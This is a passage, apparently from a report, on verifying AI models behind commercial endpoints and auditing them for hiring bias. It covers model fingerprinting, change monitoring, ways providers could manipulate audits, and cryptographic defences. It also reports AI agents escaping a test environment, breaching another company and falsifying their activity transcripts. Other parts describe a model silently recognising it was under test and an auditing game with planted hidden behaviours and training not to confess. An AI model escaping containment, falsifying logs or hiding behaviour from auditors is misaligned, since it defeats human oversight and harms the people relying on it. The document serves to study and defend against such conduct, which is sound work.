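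Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, and none had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. When they left repetition and similar penalties out of the list of configurations, the test wrongly flagged the endpoint run by Qwen's developer in 27% of audits of short answers. But allowing for more configurations raises the threshold, so the test misses more substitutions. With the same range of configurations, two older tests, including model equality testing, never detected a 10% substitution in the main comparison.

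An audit of 200 requests costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes a few minutes of computing. However, the auditor needs the claimed model's weights, so the provider of a proprietary screening model would have to share them or calculate the scores itself.

### Fingerprints from obscure facts

An auditor without access to a model's weights can use a fingerprint, a set of answers characteristic of that model. Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting (KBF) builds one from facts near the limit of a model's knowledge, such as the boiling point of an obscure chemical. Most models answer questions about common facts correctly, and a model's answers about very obscure facts vary from one attempt to the next. KBF uses questions between these extremes, which a model answers the same way each time, sometimes wrongly, and other models often answer differently.

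Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, first collect questions that the reference model answers consistently under different prompts and temperatures. They then ask the reference the same questions again to see how often it contradicts itself, and calculate a cautious upper limit on that rate, $p_0$. Finally, they put the questions to the endpoint under test. If $k$ of its $n$ valid answers differ from the stored ones, they calculate

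$$P(X \ge k), \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(n, p_0)$$

and flag the endpoint if this is below 5%. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 contradicted itself on 1.3% of 224 questions, or three of them. The 99% upper limit is then about 4.4%, so an endpoint that claims to serve this model fails if at least 16 of its 224 answers differ.

Fang and colleagues tested 16 models against one another. KBF detected all 155 substitutions that they considered economically relevant. It raised no false alarms when they retested each model against itself, or in a later round with 28 sets of questions. These two rounds total 44 tests, so the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7%.

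"Economically relevant" means that the substitute was cheaper than the claimed model or in the same price tier. KBF missed 13 of the 85 substitutions in which the endpoint served a model from a higher tier, partly because a stronger model can recall many of the facts that a weaker one can. These misses should matter to a regulator even if a customer might not mind getting a better model, because the audit didn't test that model.

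Fang and colleagues also tested 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms and found that 7 were inconsistent with their references. Six of those were advertised as serving Claude models, which were among the most expensive in the study. That would fit a motive to save money, but the test doesn't establish why the answers differed. A regulator would need further evidence, such as the reseller's routing records, before accusing anyone of substitution. Once the questions were ready, the test cost only about $0.67, even for GPT-6 Astra.

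### Hidden instructions

System prompts cause false alarms in many text-based tests. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran five small models with three system prompts: a single space, a short sentence and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. They compared each with the same model without a system prompt. The weights were identical in all 15 comparisons, so any alarm indicating a substituted model was false. Model equality testing raised 10 false alarms, including 3 for the single space, and another text-based test raised 8.

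Wang and colleagues' own test raised only one false alarm. It measures which tool a model chooses when several would do the job equally well, such as three calendar programs with different names. The auditor presents 20 such choices 50 times each and compares how often the endpoint and the reference pick each tool. Hidden instructions usually change a model's wording more than its choice of tool. The test also distinguished all 630 pairs of different models, so it did not avoid false alarms by missing real differences.

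This casts doubt on some earlier findings. Wang and colleagues report that model equality testing had flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints, but some of those hosts may only have added a system prompt. When Wang and colleagues tested nine commercial endpoints, model equality testing flagged eight and their own test flagged two. Nobody outside the hosting companies knows which result is more accurate.

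Token counts can help explain an alarm. Many hosts report how many tokens they processed in each prompt, so the auditor can compare that number with its own count of the tokens it sent. Wang and colleagues scanned 75 endpoints and found that 44% deviated from the model's official prompt template, and some of these had hidden system prompts.

What counts as a false alarm depends on the purpose of the test. A customer checking whether a host serves the right model can ignore a harmless system prompt, but a regulator can't, because an instruction to prefer candidates with local experience could change who advances even with the same weights. For the screening model, it makes sense to use a text-based test to find any difference and, if the endpoint supports tools, the tool test to help judge whether the model itself is different.

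### When a host swaps only some requests

A host can save money by sending a small share of requests to a cheaper model. If it swaps 5% of requests at random, the chance that 60 requests include at least one swap is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.954$$

So 60 requests are enough to encounter a swap about 95% of the time. Recognising it is much harder, because there will be only about three swapped answers among the 60, and each may look perfectly ordinary. Mei and colleagues' test had these detection rates with 200 requests to endpoints that claimed to serve Qwen3.8-27B:

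| Substitute and type of answer | 5% swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, short | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Smaller Qwen model, short | 29% | 83% | 100% |
| Previous Qwen release from another host, short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Previous Qwen release from its developer, long | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Sending more requests usually improves detection. When 10% of the answers were swapped, using 400 requests raised the detection rate from 33% to 62% for the previous release served by another host. But when the developer served that same release, the detection rate for long answers stayed at or below 7% in every setting.

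Other tests detect swaps only when they affect a larger share of requests. KBF, using two rounds of questions, reached a 95% detection rate when the host swapped 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models. The tool test missed an endpoint that sent 60% of GPT-5.4 requests to the cheaper "mini" version.

A swap too small to detect usually has little effect on the overall gap. If a host swaps a share $\rho$ of requests at random, the gap becomes

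$$(1-\rho)\,g + \rho\,g'$$

where $g$ is the audited model's gap and $g'$ the substitute's. With a 5% swap, a 5-point gap rises only to 6 points even if the substitute's gap is 25. But the swaps may not be random. If a host sends all Turkish-language résumés to a cheaper model, it may swap very few requests overall, yet the audited model never sees those applicants. The auditor should therefore spread identity tests across languages, times of day and types of job.

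All these tests also assume that the host doesn't recognise the auditor and give it special answers. Signed statements from secure hardware could provide stronger evidence of which program ran, if the host supports them.

### Watching for changes

An auditor can find out whether an endpoint has changed by comparing its current answers with its earlier ones, without a trusted copy of the model. These tests can use very few resources because they don't have to identify the new model.

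Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the tokens' scores and $T$ is the temperature, the model picks the higher-scoring one with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

When two tokens tie, $\Delta$ is 0 and the probability is 50%. At a temperature of 0.01, a change in the model that moves $\Delta$ to 0.05 raises the probability to 99.3%. If one token were already far ahead, the same small change would have no visible effect.

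The auditor finds these prompts by sending many short inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce different answers. It samples five of them 50 times each to establish a baseline, and later samples each three times to check for a change. A prompt split evenly between two answers gives the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time. The chance that five independent prompts all do so is 1 in 1,024.

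The researchers monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in 8. One was Together AI's announced switch from one Mistral model to another. At the endpoints' average prices, hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. In a broader search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found suitable prompts for 78%.

An even cheaper method uses the probabilities that some endpoints return for their most likely tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent a single letter to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and tracked the average log probability of each possible first token. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with publicly available weights. Of the four hosting companies or developers whose responses they report, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though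 one of the latter said it makes changes regularly. The method would cost about $0.14 per endpoint per year, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, return these probabilities.

Some endpoints joined the study late, so the total monitoring time was 42.8 endpoint-years, which gives a rate of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the screening model's three endpoints changes within a year of the audit is about 92%, if changes occur independently. This is only a rough guide, because rates varied widely between hosts, from none to 2.2 a year. It still suggests that an annual audit without monitoring would often describe a system that has since changed.

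A tied prompt may stop being tied after the model changes, so the auditor may have to find new ones. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses the same prompts for every endpoint, before and after changes. Its method accumulates evidence much as the betting test described earlier does, so the auditor can check the results at any time.

### Which updates preserve an audit's result

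These monitors can detect a single step of additional training, which might not affect who gets an interview, so repeating the full audit after every alarm would be wasteful. In January 2026, Ajarra and Basu proposed a framework for identifying which updates would leave the audited property unchanged.

The provider tells the auditor which family of models, $\mathcal{F}$, the update will come from. The auditor already has a sample of the old model's decisions and uses it to estimate the old gap. The prospect class is then the set of models in the family whose gap is close enough to the old one:

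$$\{f \in \mathcal{F} : |\mu(f) - \mu(f^*)| \le \varepsilon\}$$

Here $\mu$ is the size of the gap, regardless of its direction, $f^*$ is the model in the family whose gap is closest to the audited model's, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted difference. A weak audit finds one suitable model, and a strong audit tries to find them all. The new model can make different decisions about individual applicants as long as the gap stays about the same. This gives the provider more freedom than Yan and Zhang's manipulation-proof audit does.

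The number of decisions that a weak audit needs depends on the family's SP dimension, where SP stands for statistical parity, another name for demographic parity. The VC dimension counts every possible pattern of decisions separately, but the SP dimension merges patterns that treat the groups in the same way. Take two women and one man, for whom a linear rule can produce all $2^3 = 8$ patterns of acceptance and rejection. Advancing only the first woman gives the same gap as advancing only the second, and advancing everyone gives the same gap as advancing nobody. In Ajarra and Basu's example, the eight patterns reduce to five:

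$$2^3 + 3 - 2^2 - 2^1 = 5$$

The SP dimension is the base-2 logarithm of the largest number of distinct patterns left after merging. Here it is $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3, compared with a VC dimension of 3. Ajarra and Basu prove that a weak audit is possible only if the SP dimension is finite, and that it needs at least on the order of $\text{SP}/\varepsilon^2$ decisions.

The practical gain is limited. Ajarra and Basu note that the method requires as many decisions as learning the model, up to constant factors. Even for this simple family, their formula gives a sufficient sample size in the millions at $\varepsilon = 0.03$. The method did better in experiments on small tables of data, where a neural network or a random forest (a collection of decision trees) replaced a logistic regression model. With 1,000 decisions, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 points on COMPAS and 0.8 on student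 records. Ajarra and Basu leave language models, which have an enormous family of possible updates, to future work.

An update can also preserve one gap but change the audit's other findings. For example, it could leave the gap between men and women unchanged but treat older women much worse, or choose less qualified candidates. If the auditor can query the new model, measuring its behaviour is usually simpler than predicting it. The framework is more useful when a provider wants to know in advance what kinds of update would be acceptable.

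### When to repeat an audit

For the screening model, the provider and hosts should have to report any change to the weights, precision, system prompt, routing rules or reasoning setting. Monitoring can catch changes they don't report. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using an alert to trigger a deeper investigation, since an alert doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters.

The auditor can investigate quickly by sending the audit's original résumés to the endpoint again. If the decision changes for a share $f_1$ of the men and $f_0$ of the women, the gap on those résumés can't have moved by more than $f_1 + f_0$. Suppose the original gap was 1 point, the tolerance is 3, and half a percent of decisions changed in each group. The new gap is at most 2 points, so the auditor can probably wait, after allowing for sampling error. If 4% changed in each group, the gap could be as large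 as 9 points, so the auditor should measure it again on new résumés, along with any subgroup gaps and error rates the original audit covered.

Some events justify a repeat audit without this check: a new model version, a failed identity test, a new hosting company, or use in a new country or for a new type of job. The mix of applicants can also change while the model stays the same, and fingerprinting the model won't detect that. The regulator should therefore set an expiry date for every finding, which applies even if no change has been detected.

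## Checking that auditors and users get the same answers

The audits and identity tests described so far rely on an endpoint treating the auditor's queries like anyone else's. But a provider that recognises an audit can give the auditor different answers from the ones its users get.

A Reuters investigation based on internal company documents, republished by Carrier Management (2025), describes how Meta adapted to a regulator's test. Japanese regulators were worried about scam advertisements and checked Meta's performance by searching its public Ad Library. Meta staff ran the searches that people in Japan used most and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent, until they found none for four days in a row. Japan did not introduce the advertiser checks that Meta had feared. Meta says the deletions were not misleading, because they removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library.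 Users did stop seeing those ads, but the searches were no longer a good guide to how many other scam ads remained.

Godinot calls an audit manipulated if the auditor and a user get different answers to at least one input. By that definition, Meta's clean-up was not manipulation, since anyone running the same search got the same result. The definition also ignores intent. Researchers found that TikTok's research interface lacked some videos that were on its website and understated engagement with other videos. Godinot lists this as a discrepancy without claiming that TikTok meant to deceive.

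### How few changed answers can reverse a verdict

Suppose an audit set contains 400 résumés, half from men and half from women. Changing one woman's result from "reject" to "advance" raises the women's rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point. Two changed answers therefore shift the gap by 0.01, a full point. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, prove the general rule. To bring a gap $d$ down to the tolerance $\varepsilon$, a provider has to change at least

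$$m = \lceil (|d| - \varepsilon)\, n_{\min} \rceil$$

answers, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group in the audit set. For the German audit, with 1,000 men, 1,000 women, a 5-point gap and a 3-point tolerance, that is 20 answers out of 2,000. Unequal groups make the verdict more fragile. If women were only 40 of the 400 résumés, a single changed answer could move the gap by 2.5 points.

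A larger audit doesn't help much. With equal groups, the share of answers that must change is $(|d|-\varepsilon)/2$, which is 1% in the German case whether the auditor sends 2,000 queries or 200,000.

Auditors can't tell from the answers alone whether users get the same ones. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,500 small classifiers and tested whether a detector could distinguish a model's real answer from its answer to a different input. When the detector saw only yes-or-no answers, it did no better than chance, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had. The experiment used deliberately plausible false answers, and a "yes" to one résumé looks the same as a "yes" to another. An auditor with black-box access therefore needs some independent evidence of what the answers should have been.

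### Check queries

The simplest such evidence is a set of check queries, mixed in with the rest, for which the auditor already knows how the deployed model answers ordinary users. If the provider changes the answer to one of them, the auditor notices. Godinot, Azogagh and their co-authors give the probability of this as

$$P(\text{detected}) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{q\,m}{n}\right)^{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of queries in the audit set, $m$ is the number of answers the provider changed, $k$ is the number of check queries, and $q$ is the probability that the provider can't tell a check query from the others.

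With two changed answers among 400, 20 check queries and $q = 1$, the chance of detection is $1 - 0.995^{20}$, or about 10%. The formula treats the checks as independent draws, which slightly understates the chance of detection when there are many checks. But even by an exact calculation, the auditor would need to know the true answers to 311 of the 400 queries for a 95% chance of detection. In the German audit, where 1% of answers change, 20 checks give an 18% chance and about 300 give 95%.

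Check queries must also stay secret. If several auditors share them and one secretly works for the provider, $q$ could fall to zero. Biswas and colleagues study the risk of such an auditor.

### Comparing answers with the auditor's own labels

Auditors often have data with known correct answers, such as résumés that experienced recruiters have already assessed. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, use such labels to decide which answers are plausible. The auditor sets a threshold $\tau$ and expects any honest model to belong to the set

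$$\mathcal{H}_a = \{h : L(h, D_a) < \tau\}$$

where $D_a$ is the labelled data and $L$ the model's error on it. The auditor then tests the answers twice, once for fairness and once for accuracy. Answers that look fair but disagree too often with the labels suggest that the provider has altered them.

The labels have to be private, so a public benchmark is a poor basis for this defence. Garcia Bourrée and her co-authors prove that a provider who knows the plausible set can always find answers that pass both tests, as long as the set contains at least one fair model. If it contains none, the auditor already knows that the provider is unfair and does not need an audit.

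The method's power also depends on the labels. If the recruiters would advance 50% of men and 40% of women, answers with no gap must contradict some of their decisions, which can reveal concealment. If the recruiters would advance both groups at the same rate, fair answers can match all their decisions, and the method's theoretical detection rate is zero. For cases in between, the paper calculates a rate by assuming that every model in the plausible set is equally likely, though there is little reason to believe this about real providers.

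The method would probably fail in the German case. Suppose honest screening models disagree with recruiters on 15% of résumés and the auditor sets the threshold at 18%. Hiding the excess gap would require changing 1% of the answers. Even if every change contradicted a recruiter, disagreement would rise only to 16%.

The experiments also showed that simulated providers could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 points between groups, depending on how strict the auditor was. The researchers used US census records, with models predicting who had a job, and celebrity photographs, with models predicting features such as whether the person was smiling. They then set the threshold at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 samples. The concealable gap shrank to zero for smiling, but some of the gap remained in the other three settings even with 5,000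 samples.

Smiling is easy to recognise, so good models make few errors and the auditor can set a tight threshold. Hiring is probably harder to judge, because competent recruiters often disagree. A tight threshold would also flag an honest provider whose model is mediocre. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that every honest model falls within the plausible set, but a regulator would have to show that this is true.

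### Comparing answers with those that users get

A more direct method is to collect the answers that other users get. The auditor could send the same résumés through an ordinary employer's account or ask employers for records of past decisions. The identity tests in the previous section can then compare these answers with the auditor's own, using the employer's account as the reference.

The answers that auditors and users get rarely match perfectly, even when the provider is honest. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) allows for this. In its hiring example, the audit interface has a field for gender but the page where applicants upload résumés does not, so the auditor infers gender from first names. This inference is right 94.2% of the time on French names, so the other 5.8% of comparisons are mismatched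 even if the provider is honest.

Some mismatches are innocent, so the auditor sets a threshold that an honest provider would stay below in 95% of audits, and raises the alarm only if the number of mismatches reaches it. With 127 comparisons and an innocent mismatch rate of 5.8%, an honest provider would produce about seven mismatches on average, and the threshold is 13. The KBF fingerprinting test allows for a model's self-contradictions in much the same way.

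The researchers simulated this with a model that predicted incomes from census data and strongly favoured men. The provider changed 32% of the negative answers for women, roughly enough for the model to appear to satisfy the four-fifths rule. The researchers report that 127 comparisons, out of a budget of 750 queries, detected the changes 70% of the time. That figure seems inconsistent with the paper's formula, which gives nearly 100% for the same inputs, so an auditor should recalculate the detection rate before choosing the number of comparisons.

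The innocent mismatch rate must come from a source that the provider doesn't influence, such as a census. If the provider persuaded the auditor that 15% was normal, the alarm would not go off until there were about 27 mismatches, and the auditor could mistake a lot of manipulation for innocent mismatches. The researchers compare this to the rule that financial auditors must be independent of their clients.

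This method assesses fairness and honesty separately, which is useful because a regulator may want to respond differently to a provider that is openly unfair than to one that is fair but caught altering its answers. The method's main weakness is that the provider might also recognise the auditor's ordinary accounts. The comparison also would not have revealed anything in Meta's case, because users and regulators saw the same cleaned-up search results. The regulators there needed searches that Meta could not predict.

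### Hiding the audit set

Godinot, Azogagh and their co-authors propose a protocol, R²esPIR, that prevents the provider from learning which answers the auditor will use. It relies on private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for fetching one entry from somebody else's database without revealing which entry it was. For the screening model, it would work like this:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set of, say, 20,000 résumés. Either side can propose it, and the other can ask for additions or removals.
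2. The provider runs its model on all of them and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a digest, a short code that commits it to this table without revealing the contents.
3. The auditor secretly draws 2,000 of the résumés at random. To fetch an answer, it sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the position it wants and a 0 everywhere else.
4. The provider multiplies the table by the encrypted list and returns the result, still encrypted. The auditor decrypts it and obtains the answer.
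5. The auditor uses the digest to check that the provider hasn't altered the table, then calculates the gap as usual.

The encryption depends on Learning With Errors, the same problem that makes some subgroup searches intractable. The auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit of 2,000 résumés, so providers should find the protocol easier to accept.

A provider that wants to cheat now has to change answers across the whole candidate set. According to the paper's main theorem, it can pass with probability at least $1-\delta$ by changing

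$$\left\lceil \left(|d| - \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right) N_{\min} \right\rceil$$

answers, where $d$ is now the gap on the candidate set and $N_{\min}$ is the size of its smaller group. There are two differences from the earlier bound. The number of changes grows with the candidate set instead of the audit set, and the square root adds a safety margin, because a random sample can show a larger gap than the candidate set does.

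Detection depends on the share of answers that change, so a larger number of changes doesn't by itself make cheating easier to detect. If the groups have the same proportions in both sets, the larger size cancels out and only the safety margin makes detection easier. The theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with the chosen probability, but it doesn't prove that a provider needs that many. A provider willing to take a bigger risk could change fewer.

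In the German case, the theorem's margin for a 95% chance of passing is 9.4 points, more than the whole tolerance. The provider could not secure that guarantee even by removing the gap entirely. The theorem is cautious, though, and a normal approximation gives a better idea of the provider's real options:

| Situation | Share of answers changed | Chance of passing | Chance that 50 check queries detect it |
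|---|---|---|---|
| Provider knows the audit set and cuts the gap to 3 points | 1% | 100% | 39% |
| Audit set is hidden, provider cuts the gap to 3 points | 1% | about 50% | 39% |
| Audit set is hidden, provider removes the gap | 2.5% | about 87% | 72% |

These figures assume that the provider can't recognise any check queries. For the same amount of cheating, hiding the audit set reduces the provider's chance of passing from 100% to about 50%.

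The researchers tested the protocol on credit-card defaults, COMPAS and a collection of social media posts. In each test, the simulated provider tried to hide half of its gap, and each check query had an 80% chance of going unrecognised. With 50 check queries, the detection rate rose from 68% to 90% for racial bias on COMPAS, and it rose from 20% to 36% for gender bias on the credit-card data. For the posts, where the smaller language group made up only 8% of the candidate set, the rate rose from 1.5% to 2.8%, which is still too low to be of much use.

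Detection rates roughly doubled in most settings, partly because of how the researchers set up the comparison. The audit sets were too small for the provider to reach its target of a guaranteed 80% chance of passing, so in the calculation it removes the entire gap instead, which takes twice as many changes as removing half. A provider that cut the gap only to the tolerance would be no easier to detect than in an ordinary audit, though it would often fail the fairness test.

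The cryptography adds very little overhead. A table of 128 kibibytes can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, and one retrieval from it takes about a millisecond and 8 kibibytes of data. Even with a table of 8 gibibytes, a retrieval takes less than four seconds. These figures exclude the initial preparation of the table. Running a language model on 20,000 résumés instead of 2,000 would probably take far more computation than the retrievals.

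The protocol doesn't show that the deployed model produced the table. A provider could fill it with answers from a fairer model that no employer uses. Check queries are still needed to catch this, and they work well because a different model usually gives many different answers. If the two models disagree on 10% of résumés, 50 checks that the provider doesn't recognise will detect the substitution more than 99% of the time. The candidate set also has to resemble real applicants and should represent both groups well. Encrypting the queries would remove the need for a candidate set, but running a large model on encrypted text still takes a lot of computation. Zero-knowledge proofs can give stronger guarantees, but they require more work from the provider.

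### What a provider can still change after the audit

Even after an honest audit, a provider could switch to a model that repeats the audited answers but treats everyone else differently. As the earlier result on model capacity showed, clever selection of queries can't prevent this when models are very flexible. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room is left. If the auditor tests at most $B$ people, the provider can always increase the gap by at least

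$$\max\left\{\frac{W - B}{s_{\max}},\ 0\right\}$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the size of the larger group and $W$ is the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap if the provider reversed them. These are the rejected members of the favoured group and the accepted members of the other group.

If the 2,000 German applicants are the whole population, $W$ is 950, because the model rejected 700 men and advanced 250 women. If an auditor tests 200 people, the gap could still grow by at least $(950-200)/1{,}000$, or 75 points, which would take it from 5 points to 80. To guarantee no increase, the auditor would have to test all 950.

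The 75-point limit applies only when everyone the auditor tests is a rejected man or an advanced woman, since changing those decisions could widen the gap. Such an audit set would give a very inaccurate estimate of the current gap. Verma and colleagues therefore also consider an auditor who must test equal numbers of men and women and estimate the gap to within a set margin. With a margin of 3 points, the same 200 tests leave room for an increase of about 84 points, because tests chosen to measure the current gap are less effective at limiting how much a later model can widen it.

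These are worst cases, in which the provider can use any model that matches the audited answers. In experiments on student, credit and COMPAS data, real models left the provider much less room for manipulation. With logistic regression on COMPAS, little room remained once the auditor had tested about 50 people. A neural network left more room on the student data. The bounds also apply only to a single audit. Later audits with new queries would limit the provider further, as would monitoring through ordinary accounts.

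### When a mismatch is not deceit

Most of these methods compare an answer with a reference, and the reference can be wrong. If 1% of the auditor's check answers are mistaken, 50 checks have a 39% chance of at least one mismatch with an honest provider. The chance of catching a provider that changed 1% of its answers is the same, so an auditor who treats a single mismatch as proof can't distinguish the honest provider from the dishonest one.

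Random variation in a language model's answers makes this harder. If repeating a query changes the decision 4% of the time, as in the earlier example, an honest provider has an 87% chance of at least one mismatch in 50 checks. So the auditor has to test whether mismatches are more common than usual. A provider that changes 1% of answers raises the mismatch rate only from 4% to about 4.9%, and detecting that difference 80% of the time takes about 3,000 checks, more than the whole German audit.

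The direction of the mismatches is more informative. Random variation should turn about as many rejections into acceptances as acceptances into rejections, whereas a provider hiding a bias against women would mostly turn rejections of women into acceptances. If all the altered answers concern women, auditors can reach the same detection rate by repeating about 700 résumés from women. That is practical with automated queries, but not if recruiters have to label every résumé by hand.

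Answers can also differ systematically without any deceit, for example between hosts. If a mismatch persists after the auditor has matched the model version and settings, the auditor has good reason to demand logs and an explanation from the provider, but not enough evidence for a finding of deceit.

Such demands require legal powers. R²esPIR does too, because the regulator must be able to make a provider label thousands of candidates. Outside investigators often lack such powers. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

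For the screening model, the regulator would need this power over the three hosting companies as well as the provider. A table of answers from the provider's own servers doesn't show what a host in India returns to employers there. Each host would have to label the candidate set on the endpoint its customers use, and the auditor would need check queries for each host. If the regulator has no authority over a host, comparing answers through an ordinary employer's account may be the only option, since it doesn't depend on the host's cooperation.

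## What inside access adds, and what can be proved without it

Even honest answers show only what a model does. If the German regulator finds that the screening model advances 30% of men and 25% of women, it may also want to know what causes the gap, how many real applicants the gap has affected and whether the provider knew. To find out, an auditor needs access to the provider's weights, training data, logs or staff. Providers are often unwilling to give outsiders this access, so cryptographers have developed ways to prove some facts about a model without revealing it.

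### What each kind of access reveals

Weights make it much easier to search for failures. Suppose the model turns each résumé into $d$ numbers and calculates a score $s(x)$ from them. An auditor who can only submit inputs and read scores has to estimate the effect of each number by changing it slightly:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{s(x + \delta e_i) - s(x)}{\delta}$$

Here $\delta$ is a small change and $e_i$ restricts it to the $i$-th number. With 10,000 numbers, this takes 10,001 queries for a single résumé. An auditor with the weights can calculate all 10,000 effects, together called the gradient, in one pass back through the model. Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks are inefficient ways of estimating the gradient.

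Gradients are less useful for text than for images, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can. An auditor can still use them to choose which words to try, and might find a phrase that causes rejection but appears in only one application in 100,000. The auditor can also alter the model's internal calculations and see what makes it fail. Some failures are easier to find this way, although real résumés may never trigger them.

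An auditor with the weights can also retrain a copy. Casper and colleagues cite work in which retraining on a small number of new examples restored abilities that developers had trained a model to suppress. This matters if employers can customise the screening model, because customising it could have the same effect.

Training data can help explain a gap. If the model learned from past hiring decisions that favoured men, the auditor has a likely cause for it. The auditor can also use the data to check whether somebody planted harmful examples, or whether the model had already seen the auditor's test résumés.

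Logs record what happened to real applicants and which host and model version made each decision, but they can be wrong. When METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, they worked largely from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that the agents had researched how to falsify these transcripts. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

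Internal documents and interviews show how a company reached its conclusions. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that a survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. In interviews, staff can explain decisions that nobody wrote down, such as dropping a test. But they may misremember or protect their employer, so interviews are often most useful for learning which records to request.

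### Why billions of weights don't explain themselves

An auditor reading the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model at one per second would need about 250 years, and would probably not find a single weight that means "prefers men", because a model's behaviour comes from many weights acting together. Interpretability research tries to work out what a model's calculations mean. Much of it studies activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a particular input.

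One common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' politics. If a probe can't predict from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence against this kind of flattery than any list of harmless answers.

The same reasoning applies to hiring. Let $Z$ be the activations at a stage through which all the information about an applicant must pass. If $Z$ has the same distribution for men and women, any decision $h$ that the model calculates from it satisfies

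$$P(h(Z)=1 \mid G=1) = P(h(Z)=1 \mid G=0)$$

and the demographic parity gap is zero. In practice, a probe that fails may simply be too weak to find the difference. A probe that succeeds doesn't prove discrimination either, because a model that reads names and pronouns will probably represent an applicant's sex whether or not it uses it. The auditor can test this by changing the part of the activations that represents sex and checking whether the decisions change.

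A newer tool translates activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The first, $V$, describes an activation $a$ in words, and the second, $R$, tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making

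$$R(V(a)) \approx a$$

A description that leaves out important information makes the reconstruction worse. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers had to check their findings by other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. An auditor can't learn this from the model's answers. It matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use, even if the provider is honest.

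### Planting a behaviour and looking for it

Researchers can measure how much inside access helps by playing an auditing game, in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) automated this game. The researchers gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country.

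They planted each behaviour by training models on either conversations that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which gave $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was another language model that could chat with the target and use one additional tool. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each tool had 16 runs per model, or 896 in total.

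| Additional tool | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | Has the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | Supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | Changes activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

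The three best tools didn't use activations. Their advantage came from a helper model that wrote many varied prompts, because the same techniques without the helper did no better than chat. Tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the models trained on documents, but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence and still not help, because the investigator used the tool too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or drew no conclusion from it.

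These results count against the assumption that access to weights automatically improves an audit, but they don't refute Casper and colleagues. The investigator was a fairly small model, and a human expert might have learned more from the activations. The best tools also needed more than ordinary chat access, and many commercial endpoints don't let a user continue raw text or write the start of an answer. None of the tools used training data, logs or interviews. In a separate benchmark, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that investigators with their translation tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without the training data.

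The people who build interpretability tools are cautious about them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to explain models completely to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. The team's tools already underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

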